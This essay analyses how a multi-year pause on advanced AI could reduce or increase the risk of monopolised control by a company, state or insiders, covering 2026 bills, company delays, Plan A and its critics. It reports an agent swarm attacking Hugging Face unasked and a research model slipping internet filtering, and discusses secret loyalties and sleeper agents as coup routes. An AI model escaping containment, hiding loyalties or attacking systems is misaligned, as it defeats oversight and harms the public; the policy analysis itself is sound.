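# A multi-year pause on advanced AI: its effect on monopolised control, and what follows when it ends

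## What a pause is, and what monopolised control would be

A pause on advanced AI is a temporary halt to the development of AI systems more capable than existing ones, which stay in use. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause, but no leading developer stopped. By 2026, however, two members of the US Congress had written a bill that includes a pause, more than a thousand employees of the leading American AI companies had asked their government to prepare for slower development, and two of those companies had briefly held back some of their own training.

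Many people who want a pause want it for safety, because they think developers need time to learn how to control what they are building. Another argument concerns power. A developer that is slightly ahead may be able to use its AI to get further ahead, and a fast race could then end in monopolised control, where one company, state or small group commands AI so superior that nobody else can check it. A pause lasting years might prevent this or help bring it about, depending a good deal on the kind of pause and the kind of monopoly.

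### Frontier, lead, compute and self-improvement

The frontier is the most capable AI systems at a given time, released or not. Companies test new models and use them internally before selling them, and sometimes hold them back for longer, so judging the frontier by what is on sale underestimates it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

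A lead is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. If a company finishes a model in December that its nearest rival could match in April, its lead is four months. The difference in capability that this represents depends on the speed of progress. With slow progress, the leader has a slightly better product, but with very fast progress it might have a system that replaces engineers while its rival's only assists them. If every developer halves its speed, the lead doubles in months even though the capability gap is unchanged, because the follower needs twice as long to close it.

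Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 operations if they ran at full use for 100 days (8.64 million seconds). Rule-makers like such numbers because an inspector can count chips and read electricity meters, while capability is hard to measure and harder to predict. But compute is only a stand-in for capability, because better methods extract more capability from the same arithmetic. One reader who commented on a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, feared that researchers would publish an algorithm efficient enough for superhuman AI on modest hardware.

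Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors, which do the same in turn. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the phrase for the case where a system designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement is already starting to happen across the industry. The two statements are compatible, since he is describing a partial loop in which AI speeds up researchers who remain in charge. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times. This loop is also the main reason to worry that a lead of a few months could become permanent, because the developer with the best model would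 also have the best researcher for building the next one.

### Five measures that stop different things

A definition of a pause should specify what a company that has just finished training the world's best model may no longer do.

Under a pause, the company with the best model may not train a better one. The 2023 letter is the standard example. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors"; if that did not happen, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The Senate Legislative Counsel (2026) copied the passage into a draft bill. Under the letter's terms, OpenAI could have gone on selling its model, buying chips and looking for better training methods, and its weaker rivals could have gone on training up to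 the level of GPT-4. A pause on all large training runs, whatever their expected result, would have kept those rivals at their existing level.

A moratorium on building data centres still leaves developers free to train on the machines they already have. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would halt the building of new data centres until Congress passes safety legislation.

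A slowdown still lets the company train a successor, but later or in smaller steps. The popular term for this in 2026 is "pacing", which in Amodei's usage "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". *How to pace the US frontier*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, defines pacing more exactly as controlling when developers in a given country, or in the whole world, build AIs that exceed a set level of capability. Leicht (2026), who dislikes pauses, contrasts them with pacing in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*. He sees halting and then resuming from a worse position as a blunder, whereas pacing means choosing a speed and going faster again when security and institutions can bear it. He also complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, and he is right that the word covers mechanisms with little in common.

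A capability ceiling is a limit on how capable any developer's systems may be. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly every intellectual task. The ceiling could be raised, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that safeguards would have to be in place before each increase. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman as saying that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases "and as human capabilities grow". A developer may advance as fast as it likes below the ceiling. A ceiling well above today's systems therefore stops nothing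 now, and when it first takes effect, it restricts only the leading developer while the others keep advancing.

Waiting periods stop less than any of these. Under the rule Anthropic adopted in November 2026, the company must wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. During those days it may sell the model, use it for security work, or start training the next one. Research also continues with the previous model. This is the main objection in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), since the previous model is only slightly behind.

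A permanent ban has no exit condition, meaning no date, test or decision that would end it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would forbid any person or entity to develop or deploy superintelligence. In principle, a company could keep improving its models forever as long as they stayed below that threshold. The Act defines superintelligence as AI that shows, or that someone could easily modify to show, capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. It also includes AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching people is a much lower bar than outperforming the best experts at nearly everything. On 3 September 2026, the day Sanders announced the legislation, OpenAI released its model Astra, and Brockman said that it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence,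 according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If he was right, the ban might cover a product already on sale, and would work more like an indefinite pause combined with a recall than a limit on distant future models.

Some proposals fall between a pause and a permanent ban. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others have called for a prohibition on superintelligence, "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, along with strong public support. This is closer to a pause because the prohibition could end, though the conditions for ending it are demanding.

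### Three forms of monopolised control

Monopolised control could take three forms. In company control, one company's models are so much better than anyone else's that neither its competitors nor its own government could resist what it did with them. In state control, one state commands AI that no other state can counter, whether the systems belong to its army or to firms it can direct. In insider control, a few people inside a company or government have exclusive use of the best systems and can act without the institution's consent.

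Each of these can occur without the others. A state could be far ahead of the rest of the world while five of its companies compete with each other. A single company could be far ahead of its competitors and still answer to courts and a legislature that can restrain it. Insider control does not require a national lead because it depends on the insiders' advantage over their own colleagues, voters or judges, so a handful of officials could have it in a country that is not ahead of any other.

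People who warn about concentrated power tend to focus on one of these. OpenAI argues that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", which addresses little beyond company control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) insists that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which is about state control. Both arguments are reasonable, and both come from companies that want to keep building AI. According to Axios' *First look*, the AI Futures Project counts concentrated power in companies and in countries among the problems that more time would ease.

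A measure can reduce the risk of one form of monopolised control and increase the risk of another, because each form depends on a different gap in capabilities. Suppose that the United States alone halts frontier training. No American company can then pull away from its American competitors, so the risk that one company gains control at home falls. But Chinese developers carry on, so the gap between the two countries narrows and may reverse. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil (train on the outputs of) and worse algorithms and models to steal. This argument holds while Chinese companies depend on American ones, and it weakens as they catch up.

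If a company keeps developing models but stops releasing them, fewer outsiders can misuse or copy the newest systems, but insiders gain exclusive use of them, which is one ingredient of insider control. Anthropic's pause on general release has this side effect whatever the company's motives. Its 14-day rule does not change insiders' exclusive use, because staff may use the new model during the wait for anything except capabilities research. The rule's effect on company control depends on where the companies stand in the race. A clear leader that waits loses a little of its lead, while a company that is level with a competitor and waits alone gives that competitor a small lead.

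An agreement between Washington and Beijing could keep both states and all their companies roughly level, but it would also give officials a large role in deciding who may train what. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a participant pointed out that the two governments could probably run projects hidden from the parties checking the agreement, with more compute and knowledge than any outsider has. Judging a pause therefore depends on knowing whom it binds and who keeps access to the best systems while it lasts.

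### Proposals and delays, 2023 to 2026

The objection to the 2023 letter still shapes the debate. Amodei writes that the question then was what anyone would do with the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive anyone very effectively, so studying their risks would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He thinks current models have changed the answer.

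In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it describes as what it thinks should happen, not as a prediction. Under Plan A the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown, several companies in several countries advance slowly and openly, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Plan S is the project's label for a longer and stricter international halt, for which it cites a draft treaty from November 2025. In discussion of the scenario, the purpose of Plan S is described as buying more than 25 years, and one author called it "a serious proposal" that "might even be better than Plan A". By the definitions above, Plan A is a slowdown and Plan S is a pause.

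At the end of July, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a slowdown itself. More than 1,300 people across every US frontier company signed the letter, as Fist and Khan report.

*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill on 23 September that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until the department is running and has set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The department would monitor frontier systems and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown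 commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls against superintelligence anywhere. The sponsors' summary doesn't specify the length of the pause, which would end within months if the department worked quickly but could last years if it deadlocked.

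Amodei's September essay gives two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuous, employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and alone. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. He argues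 that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September an internal OpenAI research model found a gap in the filtering meant to keep it off the internet. In response, OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models. It resumed reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and internal use on 1 October, after adding safeguards, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

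Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlines legislation based on the plan. It would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and auditing, and host embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and to control the pace of frontier development more generally. The speed limit is the waiting period, for which he recommends 60 to 90 days. He calls it a "control rod", after the device that keeps a nuclear reaction from running away, and presents Anthropic's 14 days as an experiment that the company may lengthen. He also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although Scientific American reported that Anthropic had earlier floated a global mechanism to slow or even pause it.

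Anthropic also postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Landymore quotes Amodei as saying that the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). No incident prompted the delay, and the company says it will extend the delay if the work is unfinished in January. Staff who moved to security in the meantime found and fixed over 18,000 problems in the company's internal systems, which suggests that even a short delay can have some use. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) notes that both companies acknowledge a competitive disadvantage.

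Olle Häggström (2026) criticises the 14-day offer in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared Amodei's position to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and proposing to slow to 50, when he thought the only sane course was to stop. After the offer, he changed the 50 to 85. Even a reader who thinks he overstates the danger can accept that the slowdown on offer is small.

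None of the delays so far is a multi-year pause. OpenAI was training again eleven days after the incident that made it stop, and Anthropic has put off one stage of one model by six weeks or a little more. Each company acted alone, and neither delay bound a competitor. Of the measures described here, only Plan S and the interim pause in the Sanders bill could halt frontier development for years, and neither is in force.

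## How a pause could reduce the risk of monopolised control

The argument that a pause would protect against monopolised control has four premises:

1. Very capable AI would let a small group seize power or keep it.
2. The danger grows with the gap in capability between the leader and everyone else.
3. Fast progress turns a small lead in time into a large gap in capability.
4. A pause narrows the gap, or gives other people time to build checks on the leader.

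Anyone who accepts all four should expect a pause to lower the risk, at least while it lasts. The fourth is the weakest, because it is true of only some pauses.

### Could a small group take power with AI?

Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the ministries and most of the population to keep working, and loses power if too many of them stop cooperating. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could remove this dependence on other people. It concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. If such AI used computing power as efficiently as a human brain, a company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies around the clock by 2030.

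Forethought names three risk factors: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access. Singular loyalty means that an institution's AI workforce obeys one person. This can happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of the report's examples, an army under pressure from a rival power buys robots to replace soldiers. The manufacturers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority when they conflict. The head of state can then get the robots to carry out some illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused.

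A secret loyalty is an allegiance that an AI hides. A chief executive whose researchers are mostly AI systems could tell them to build a secret loyalty to him into the next generation of models. Each generation would then build it into the next, until one controlled military equipment. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them. Forethought accepts that such deception was crude in 2025, and that secretly building a loyalty into a prominent model would have been very difficult. It expects this to become easier as AI takes over the development work and fewer people oversee that work.

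A few people with exclusive access to the best AI systems could hack an army's robots, develop weapons without employing anyone who might blow the whistle, or get better political and legal advice than their opponents. They would not need to defeat a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. Exclusive access also helps with secret loyalties, since an executive with the best research AI can hide them from auditors who have weaker tools. Once in power, the group could use AI to replace striking workers and eventually its own allies, which is why Forethought thinks such a regime might last indefinitely.

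One objection is that intelligence does not bring this much power. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who sees an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people like him who don't. The article disagrees with Lee but says its author has found no argument that persuades such sceptics.

The objection is stronger against some routes to power than others. Replacing an army takes large numbers of reliable robots and legal permission to use them. Séb Krier, an AI company employee quoted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, argues that the AI Futures Project moves too quickly from AI that can perform a task to robots that can replace nearly all human labour. He was criticising an economic forecast, but his point also applies to robot soldiers. It is much weaker against hacking or political strategy,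 which need no new factories.

In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project notes that a president could hardly use a nuclear arsenal to become dictator at home, because threatening one's own cities rarely helps win a domestic struggle. He expects superintelligence to be useful in those struggles too. Opinion surveys provide limited evidence about monopolised control. The Council on Foreign Relations found that almost 70% of the experts it surveyed expect frontier AI companies to be the most powerful nonstate actors by 2035, but the most powerful nonstate actor could still be much weaker than a government.

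So the first premise is plausible for AI well beyond expert level, and more plausible for exclusive access than for robot armies. Forethought also believes that countermeasures could make the risk very low if work on them starts early enough. If that is right, people can prevent this danger, and the case for a pause depends on whether they need extra time to do it.

### Does a larger gap mean more danger?

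If everyone had equally good AI, people planning a coup would face opponents with equally good hackers and strategists. Forethought therefore considers the risk much higher when one project is far ahead. An auditor with weaker AI may miss a loyalty hidden in a more advanced system. An army that wants the best systems may have only one supplier, and nobody outside that supplier may be competent to inspect them. A hacker with a big enough advantage might find flaws in many different military systems at once.

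For now, some dangerous skills spread quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a research newsletter, describe a controlled test of GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one whose trained weights anyone can download). It built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that had not yet reached users. This ability puts Firefox users at risk, but no single group controls access to it.

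The premise has exceptions, though. Forethought sees a serious risk even when several companies are level, because the executives of any one of them, or officials with power over it, could still misuse their position. Levelling the companies does nothing to reduce this risk of insider control. Kokotajlo similarly worries that in a world with no single leader, "a dozen CEOs and three presidents" might rule together as an oligarchy.

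A closing gap between the leader and its followers can also be dangerous. Kokotajlo points out that a country able to destroy its competitors would have a pressing reason to do so before they caught up and it lost its advantage. He means this as a criticism of racing, but a pause that lets followers catch up would put a leader in the same position for a while. If the gap is still small when the pause begins, the leader has the same motive but isn't able to destroy its competitors, which is a reason to begin early.

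The danger probably rises sharply at some threshold, rather than steadily as one group's lead in AI grows. A company whose chatbot is slightly better than its rivals' doesn't threaten any government, and a group that can already defeat everyone gains little from being further ahead. Nobody knows where the threshold lies between these two cases.

### How three months can become thirty

Suppose we measure capability in months of ordinary progress, where one month is what developers would achieve in a month without help from AI. If the leader has a lead of *L* months and has been advancing at *s* times the ordinary speed throughout, then

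gap = *L* × *s*.

At the ordinary speed of research, a three-month lead equals three months of progress. If AI speeds up research tenfold, the same lead equals thirty months of progress at the ordinary speed. That is roughly the gap between the best models of June 2024 and those of December 2026, ignoring any speedup from AI near the end of that period.

The faster research does not lengthen the lead in time. When the follower reaches the point where the leader began to accelerate, it accelerates too, and from then on it stays three months behind in time and thirty months behind in progress. Something else would have to lengthen the lead, and Forethought suggests that a frontrunner might buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on competitors or sabotage their projects. Copying by the follower shortens the lead.

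*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures current leads by taking an open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures depend on the date chosen, because the lag grows by a day every day until the next release. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Because Kimi is Chinese, 93 days is also a rough estimate of the American lead over China in released models.

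Most other measurements put the followers further behind. The research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. In cybersecurity, the best of them scored about as well as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. This difference may be because developers of open models prepare for questions they have seen.

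The table below converts some of these leads into months of ordinary progress. The middle column is close to the present situation if Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, as estimated.

| Lead over the best open-weight models | In time | Gap at double speed | Gap at tenfold speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined index, 3 December (Raschka) | 3 months | 6 months | 31 months |
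| Average since January (Epoch AI) | 4 months | 8 months | 40 months |
| Cybersecurity, October (Mantell and Stewart) | 6–7 months | 12–14 months | 60–70 months |

The leading companies are closer to each other than to the open-weight developers. Mantell and Stewart report that in October, Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and Google was the closest it had been to the lead since February. A month later, Anthropic had set a new record. No single company seems to have a long lead in released models.

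Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models. If a company keeps its best model private for three months, the public, including regulators, is three months further behind than these comparisons show. At tenfold speed, those three months would add thirty months of progress to the gap.

The tenfold speedup is an assumption, and AI may never accelerate research that much. Krier cites an Epoch AI finding that better algorithms have mattered less, relative to computing power, since the growth of computing power accelerated around 2018. If progress mainly requires more chips, even a brilliant AI researcher has to wait for someone to build them, and *s* may stay in the low single digits. But the premise doesn't require a sudden leap. The AI Futures Project expects a smooth acceleration lasting months or years. If going from human-level research to superintelligence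 took one year, a company with a three-month lead would reach superintelligence when its rival was three-quarters of the way there.

### A freeze keeps the gap, while a ceiling can close it

If company A has the best model, company B is three months of ordinary progress behind and company C is ten months behind, freezing all three for a year leaves those gaps unchanged. The freeze stops A's lead from growing, which has some value if research was about to speed up, but it also stops B and C from catching up.

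Suppose a rule forbids anyone from going beyond A's present level. At ordinary speed, B reaches that ceiling after three months and C after ten, or sooner if they copy A's methods. The 2023 open letter proposed a six-month pause of this kind, with the ceiling at GPT-4. That would have given a company like B enough time to catch up, but not a company like C.

The starting date matters because a delay lets A extend its lead. If the same rule arrives after A has spent three months doing research at ten times the ordinary speed, B is thirty months behind and needs two and a half years to catch up at ordinary speed. This is the best reason I can draw from the arithmetic for a pause of several years instead of several months, and it is equally a reason to start the pause without delay.

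Followers take longer to reach a ceiling that rises. The time they need is the gap divided by the difference between their speed and the ceiling's. If B is thirty months behind and works at ordinary speed while the ceiling rises at half that speed, B needs sixty months. If the ceiling rises as fast as B can work, B never reaches it.

A pause that held every country to the same limit on model capability would still leave some with more chips than others. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. Even if both countries had identical models, the United States would have an advantage because it could run about seven times as many copies.

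A pause can also give people time to build checks, even under a freeze, because the checks don't depend on rivals catching up. Forethought wants developers to audit models for secret loyalties, train them to refuse to help with coups, and maintain security that even senior executives cannot get around. It wants governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no single person commands enough of it to stage a coup. These checks also address insider control, which a ceiling does little to prevent. But a pause doesn't ensure that anyone builds them, and a government that benefits from weak checks may prefer to keep them weak.

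### How Plan A would spread control

Plan A combines a rising ceiling on AI capability with checks. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the plan, explains that the United States and China would raise the ceiling together, at the same rate. Existing companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would keep training models below it, and people everywhere could use them. In the mid-2030s the ceiling would stop at about the level of the best human experts. The companies would then have years to catch up with one another, while governments would control the ceiling.

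Developers would have to publish their research, including model architectures and training methods, so that those behind could catch up. What customers do with the models would stay private. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that publication and a ban on very fast progress would together bring other companies and countries to the frontier. Publication is also meant to expose secret loyalties. He compares publication to the ingredient list on food, which lets buyers check a claim they would otherwise have to take on trust.

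Developers would not publish the weights. The AI Futures Project's reply to Krier explains that removing a finished model's refusals takes far less computing power than training a new model from published code, so open weights would help terrorists and covert projects more than published code would. Without the weights, the ingredients list is less complete than it sounds. A reader commenting on the reply said that to audit a model today he would rather have the weights than the code and data, because more inspection techniques work on weights. A project member disagreed but conceded that most of the training data would sit in a closed database that only AI systems could audit fully. Outsiders would then have to trust the auditing AI.

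Plan A would also limit the growth of computing power and robots to one doubling a year and pay citizens a dividend from the proceeds, so that people who lose their jobs to AI keep some economic power. Kokotajlo told the interviewer that public scrutiny would not be enough to stop a president who wanted to be a dictator. He claims that Plan A would leave power less concentrated than the alternatives his group considered would, but does not promise that it would be less concentrated than it is today.

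Krier thinks a ceiling is a bad way to spread a technology, and likens it to "calling rent control a housing-supply policy". He also expects compulsory publication to discourage companies from inventing anything. The AI Futures Project replies that it wants fewer new algorithms, because nobody can take one back once it has been discovered. That answers the complaint about invention, but Krier's point still matters for companies behind the leaders. A ceiling makes it possible for them to catch up, but doing so costs money, and a company might not spend it to reach a level where a dozen others already sell much the same product.

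### Davidson's objection: dry tinder

Tom Davidson supports the basic idea of Plan A, but in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* he argues that it builds up the potential for a faster intelligence explosion (very fast progress driven by AI research), which is what it is meant to control. The plan would hold back software from about 2030 while the world kept building chips. By his reading of the plan's figures, total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. One that would have taken a year before the deal might therefore take two weeks in 2033 and about a day in 2040. Anyone who broke the deal could also start using all the published algorithms that regulators had banned as too dangerous.

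This matters for monopolised control because, at 25 times the speed, a week's head start in 2033 is worth as much as 25 weeks before the deal. Even if Plan A brought everyone level, one project could still get decisively ahead in days. Each party would know this, and might be tempted to go first for fear that another would. As more companies and countries gained the necessary chips and software, each party would have more rivals to worry about.

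Plan A proposes making the new computing power easy to destroy. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. If either country cheated, the other would destroy the cheater's data centres. Davidson doubts that anyone could detect cheating and act on it within days, but his main worry is that the other country might be unwilling to act. Fear of retaliation could prevent an attack, as it does in nuclear deterrence. Even if the United States cheated, China might leave American data centres alone and join the race, because attacking them would mean losing its own and facing certain economic ruin.

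Having more countries at the frontier gives any one of them fewer chances to dominate while the pause agreement holds, but it also makes the agreement harder to enforce. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would have to be within China's reach and others within America's. The United States alone could then no longer stop Europe, and China and Europe could break the agreement together.

Davidson also thinks Plan A would strengthen China too much. The United States would go from having ten times as much computing power as China before the deal to less than twice as much by 2040, and China would have all the published algorithms. If the deal then collapsed, he thinks China could win the race and the likely result would be a single global dictator. Kokotajlo describes the same terms more mildly, saying that America gives up its lead in algorithms and keeps its lead in chips. Both descriptions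 are accurate, but they disagree about how likely the deal is to collapse. Davidson calls his objection "far from decisive" because he expects Plan A to reduce the danger of AI taking over by much more than it increases the danger from China.

Davidson leans towards the reverse design, in which governments ban new chip factories and data centres and let capabilities grow slowly through better software. This would leave less unused computing power for a cheat to exploit. Governments could also switch to building chips later if software turned out to be the more dangerous route, whereas few would agree to demolish factories already built. He acknowledges that this design has drawbacks. Algorithms leak to covert projects more easily than chips do, and more efficient models may reason in ways that people cannot read. The design would also preserve roughly the present distribution of chips, with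 the United States far ahead of everyone else. Davidson wants to keep more of that balance between the United States and China, but people who fear an American monopoly as much as a Chinese one would have less reason to accept the design.

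## How a pause could concentrate control instead

In a 2023 online debate about pausing AI, Quintin Pope argued that AI tends to centralise power with or without regulation. A company can train an AI, test it in millions of situations and reset it when it misbehaves, which no employer can do with staff, so AI gives its owner an unusually obedient workforce. The best AI also goes to whoever can pay for the most computing power. Regulation can weaken or strengthen this tendency. Pope thought that pausing all the leading labs would very likely weaken it, because others could catch up, but that pausing half of them would let the other half pull away. He considered rules that create lasting inequality in who may use the best AI to be among the riskiest. He also warned against approval panels with broad discretion, because whoever controlled one could veto other people's uses of AI.

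Pope's premise that AI would stay easy to control as it improved looks weaker now. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports, from more than two dozen sources, that the two companies' newest internal models have been very hard to contain in tests. A company could hardly use AI that it can't control to gain power over everyone else. But developers would spend much of a pause trying to fix this problem, and if they succeeded, the owners of the best models would have the obedient workforce that Pope described.

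A pause could concentrate control by protecting the leading companies or by prolonging their exclusive use of private models. It could also do so by exempting the military, by letting governments control chips and see what people do with AI, or by failing to bind the people who run the pause.

### Protecting the companies that are already ahead

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option of pausing frontier AI development. Futurism called the timing convenient, saying that stopping the industry then would "cement Anthropic's dominance". Anthropic had recently passed OpenAI to become the most valuable AI company, with a valuation of $1 trillion, and its models were reputed to be the best in the field.

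During a pause, a company with a finished model can keep selling it, while a newcomer is not allowed to train one. The incumbent also saves the cost of its next model and keeps its customers, who have no better alternative. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026). A few years of that revenue without a serious new competitor would pay for many chips to use when the pause ended.

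The charge that a pause would preserve Anthropic's lead is right about a freeze on all large training runs, but not about a ceiling at the level of Anthropic's best model, which would let everyone else catch up. Anthropic asked for "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier" to stop under the same conditions, which seems to leave a lab well behind the frontier free to keep training. On that reading, Anthropic would keep its lead over OpenAI and lose some of its lead over smaller companies.

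Critics also accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage. This charge is more about licensing than pausing, but most of the slowdowns that companies propose would work through licensing. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed mandatory outside testing of models above a threshold of training compute in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that failed. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts for a process like this, while startups and open-source developers would find the process much harder.

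David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar and now co-chair of his science and technology council, has made the charge repeatedly, including after Amodei's second essay on pacing, which proposed audits, evaluators and a waiting period. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his reason: "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He also thinks the plan cannot work for the many small custom models that businesses are building.

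Compliance costs of $65 million a year would be 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at the August rate, but more than most startups' income. Lotz reports that Amodei also wants a federal law to set minimum requirements that states may exceed. A small company might then have to pay to comply with several sets of rules.

Kahn reports Amodei's reply that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies whose revenue or spending on training is below a set level, or apply only to the most advanced models. These limits answer much of what Sacks says about small custom models, though lawmakers would still have to decide whether a small company that adapts a very large model counts as having made it. They also carry a safety risk. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small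 models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

An exemption by size ends when a company grows, so an ambitious startup would start paying for testing and auditors at about the time it became a real competitor. By then, these costs would be small next to its others. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, says that training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars and that this expense is a main cause of concentration. A company that can raise billions for training can probably find tens of millions for auditors. The fixed costs of testing are therefore a good reason to exempt small developers, but not to oppose testing at the frontier. A ban on large training runs is a much bigger obstacle to a new competitor, since the company can't overcome it by raising more money.

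Senior people at Anthropic's rivals also want the means to slow down. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists OpenAI's and Meta's chief scientists and Google's head of AI safety among the signatories of the July letter. They are unlikely to have signed a plan to entrench Anthropic, so the letter is evidence against a scheme by one company. But they might sign a plan that entrenched all four companies, so the letter is little help in judging whether a cartel is the aim.

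In September, Sacks told the companies to slow down if they wanted to, without asking for anything in return, and proposed disciplining AI through product liability instead of an approval regime, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. His approach would avoid a licensing office that incumbents could capture. However, a voluntary slowdown restrains only the companies that volunteer, which is the unequal pause that Pope warned about in 2023. Liability isn't obviously better for small companies either, since a lawsuit that Google could settle might put a startup out of business.

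### Exclusive use of models nobody else has

A ban on training lets a company keep the models it has already trained. In 2023 this hardly mattered, because the open letter set its limit at GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their products, according to Mills. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

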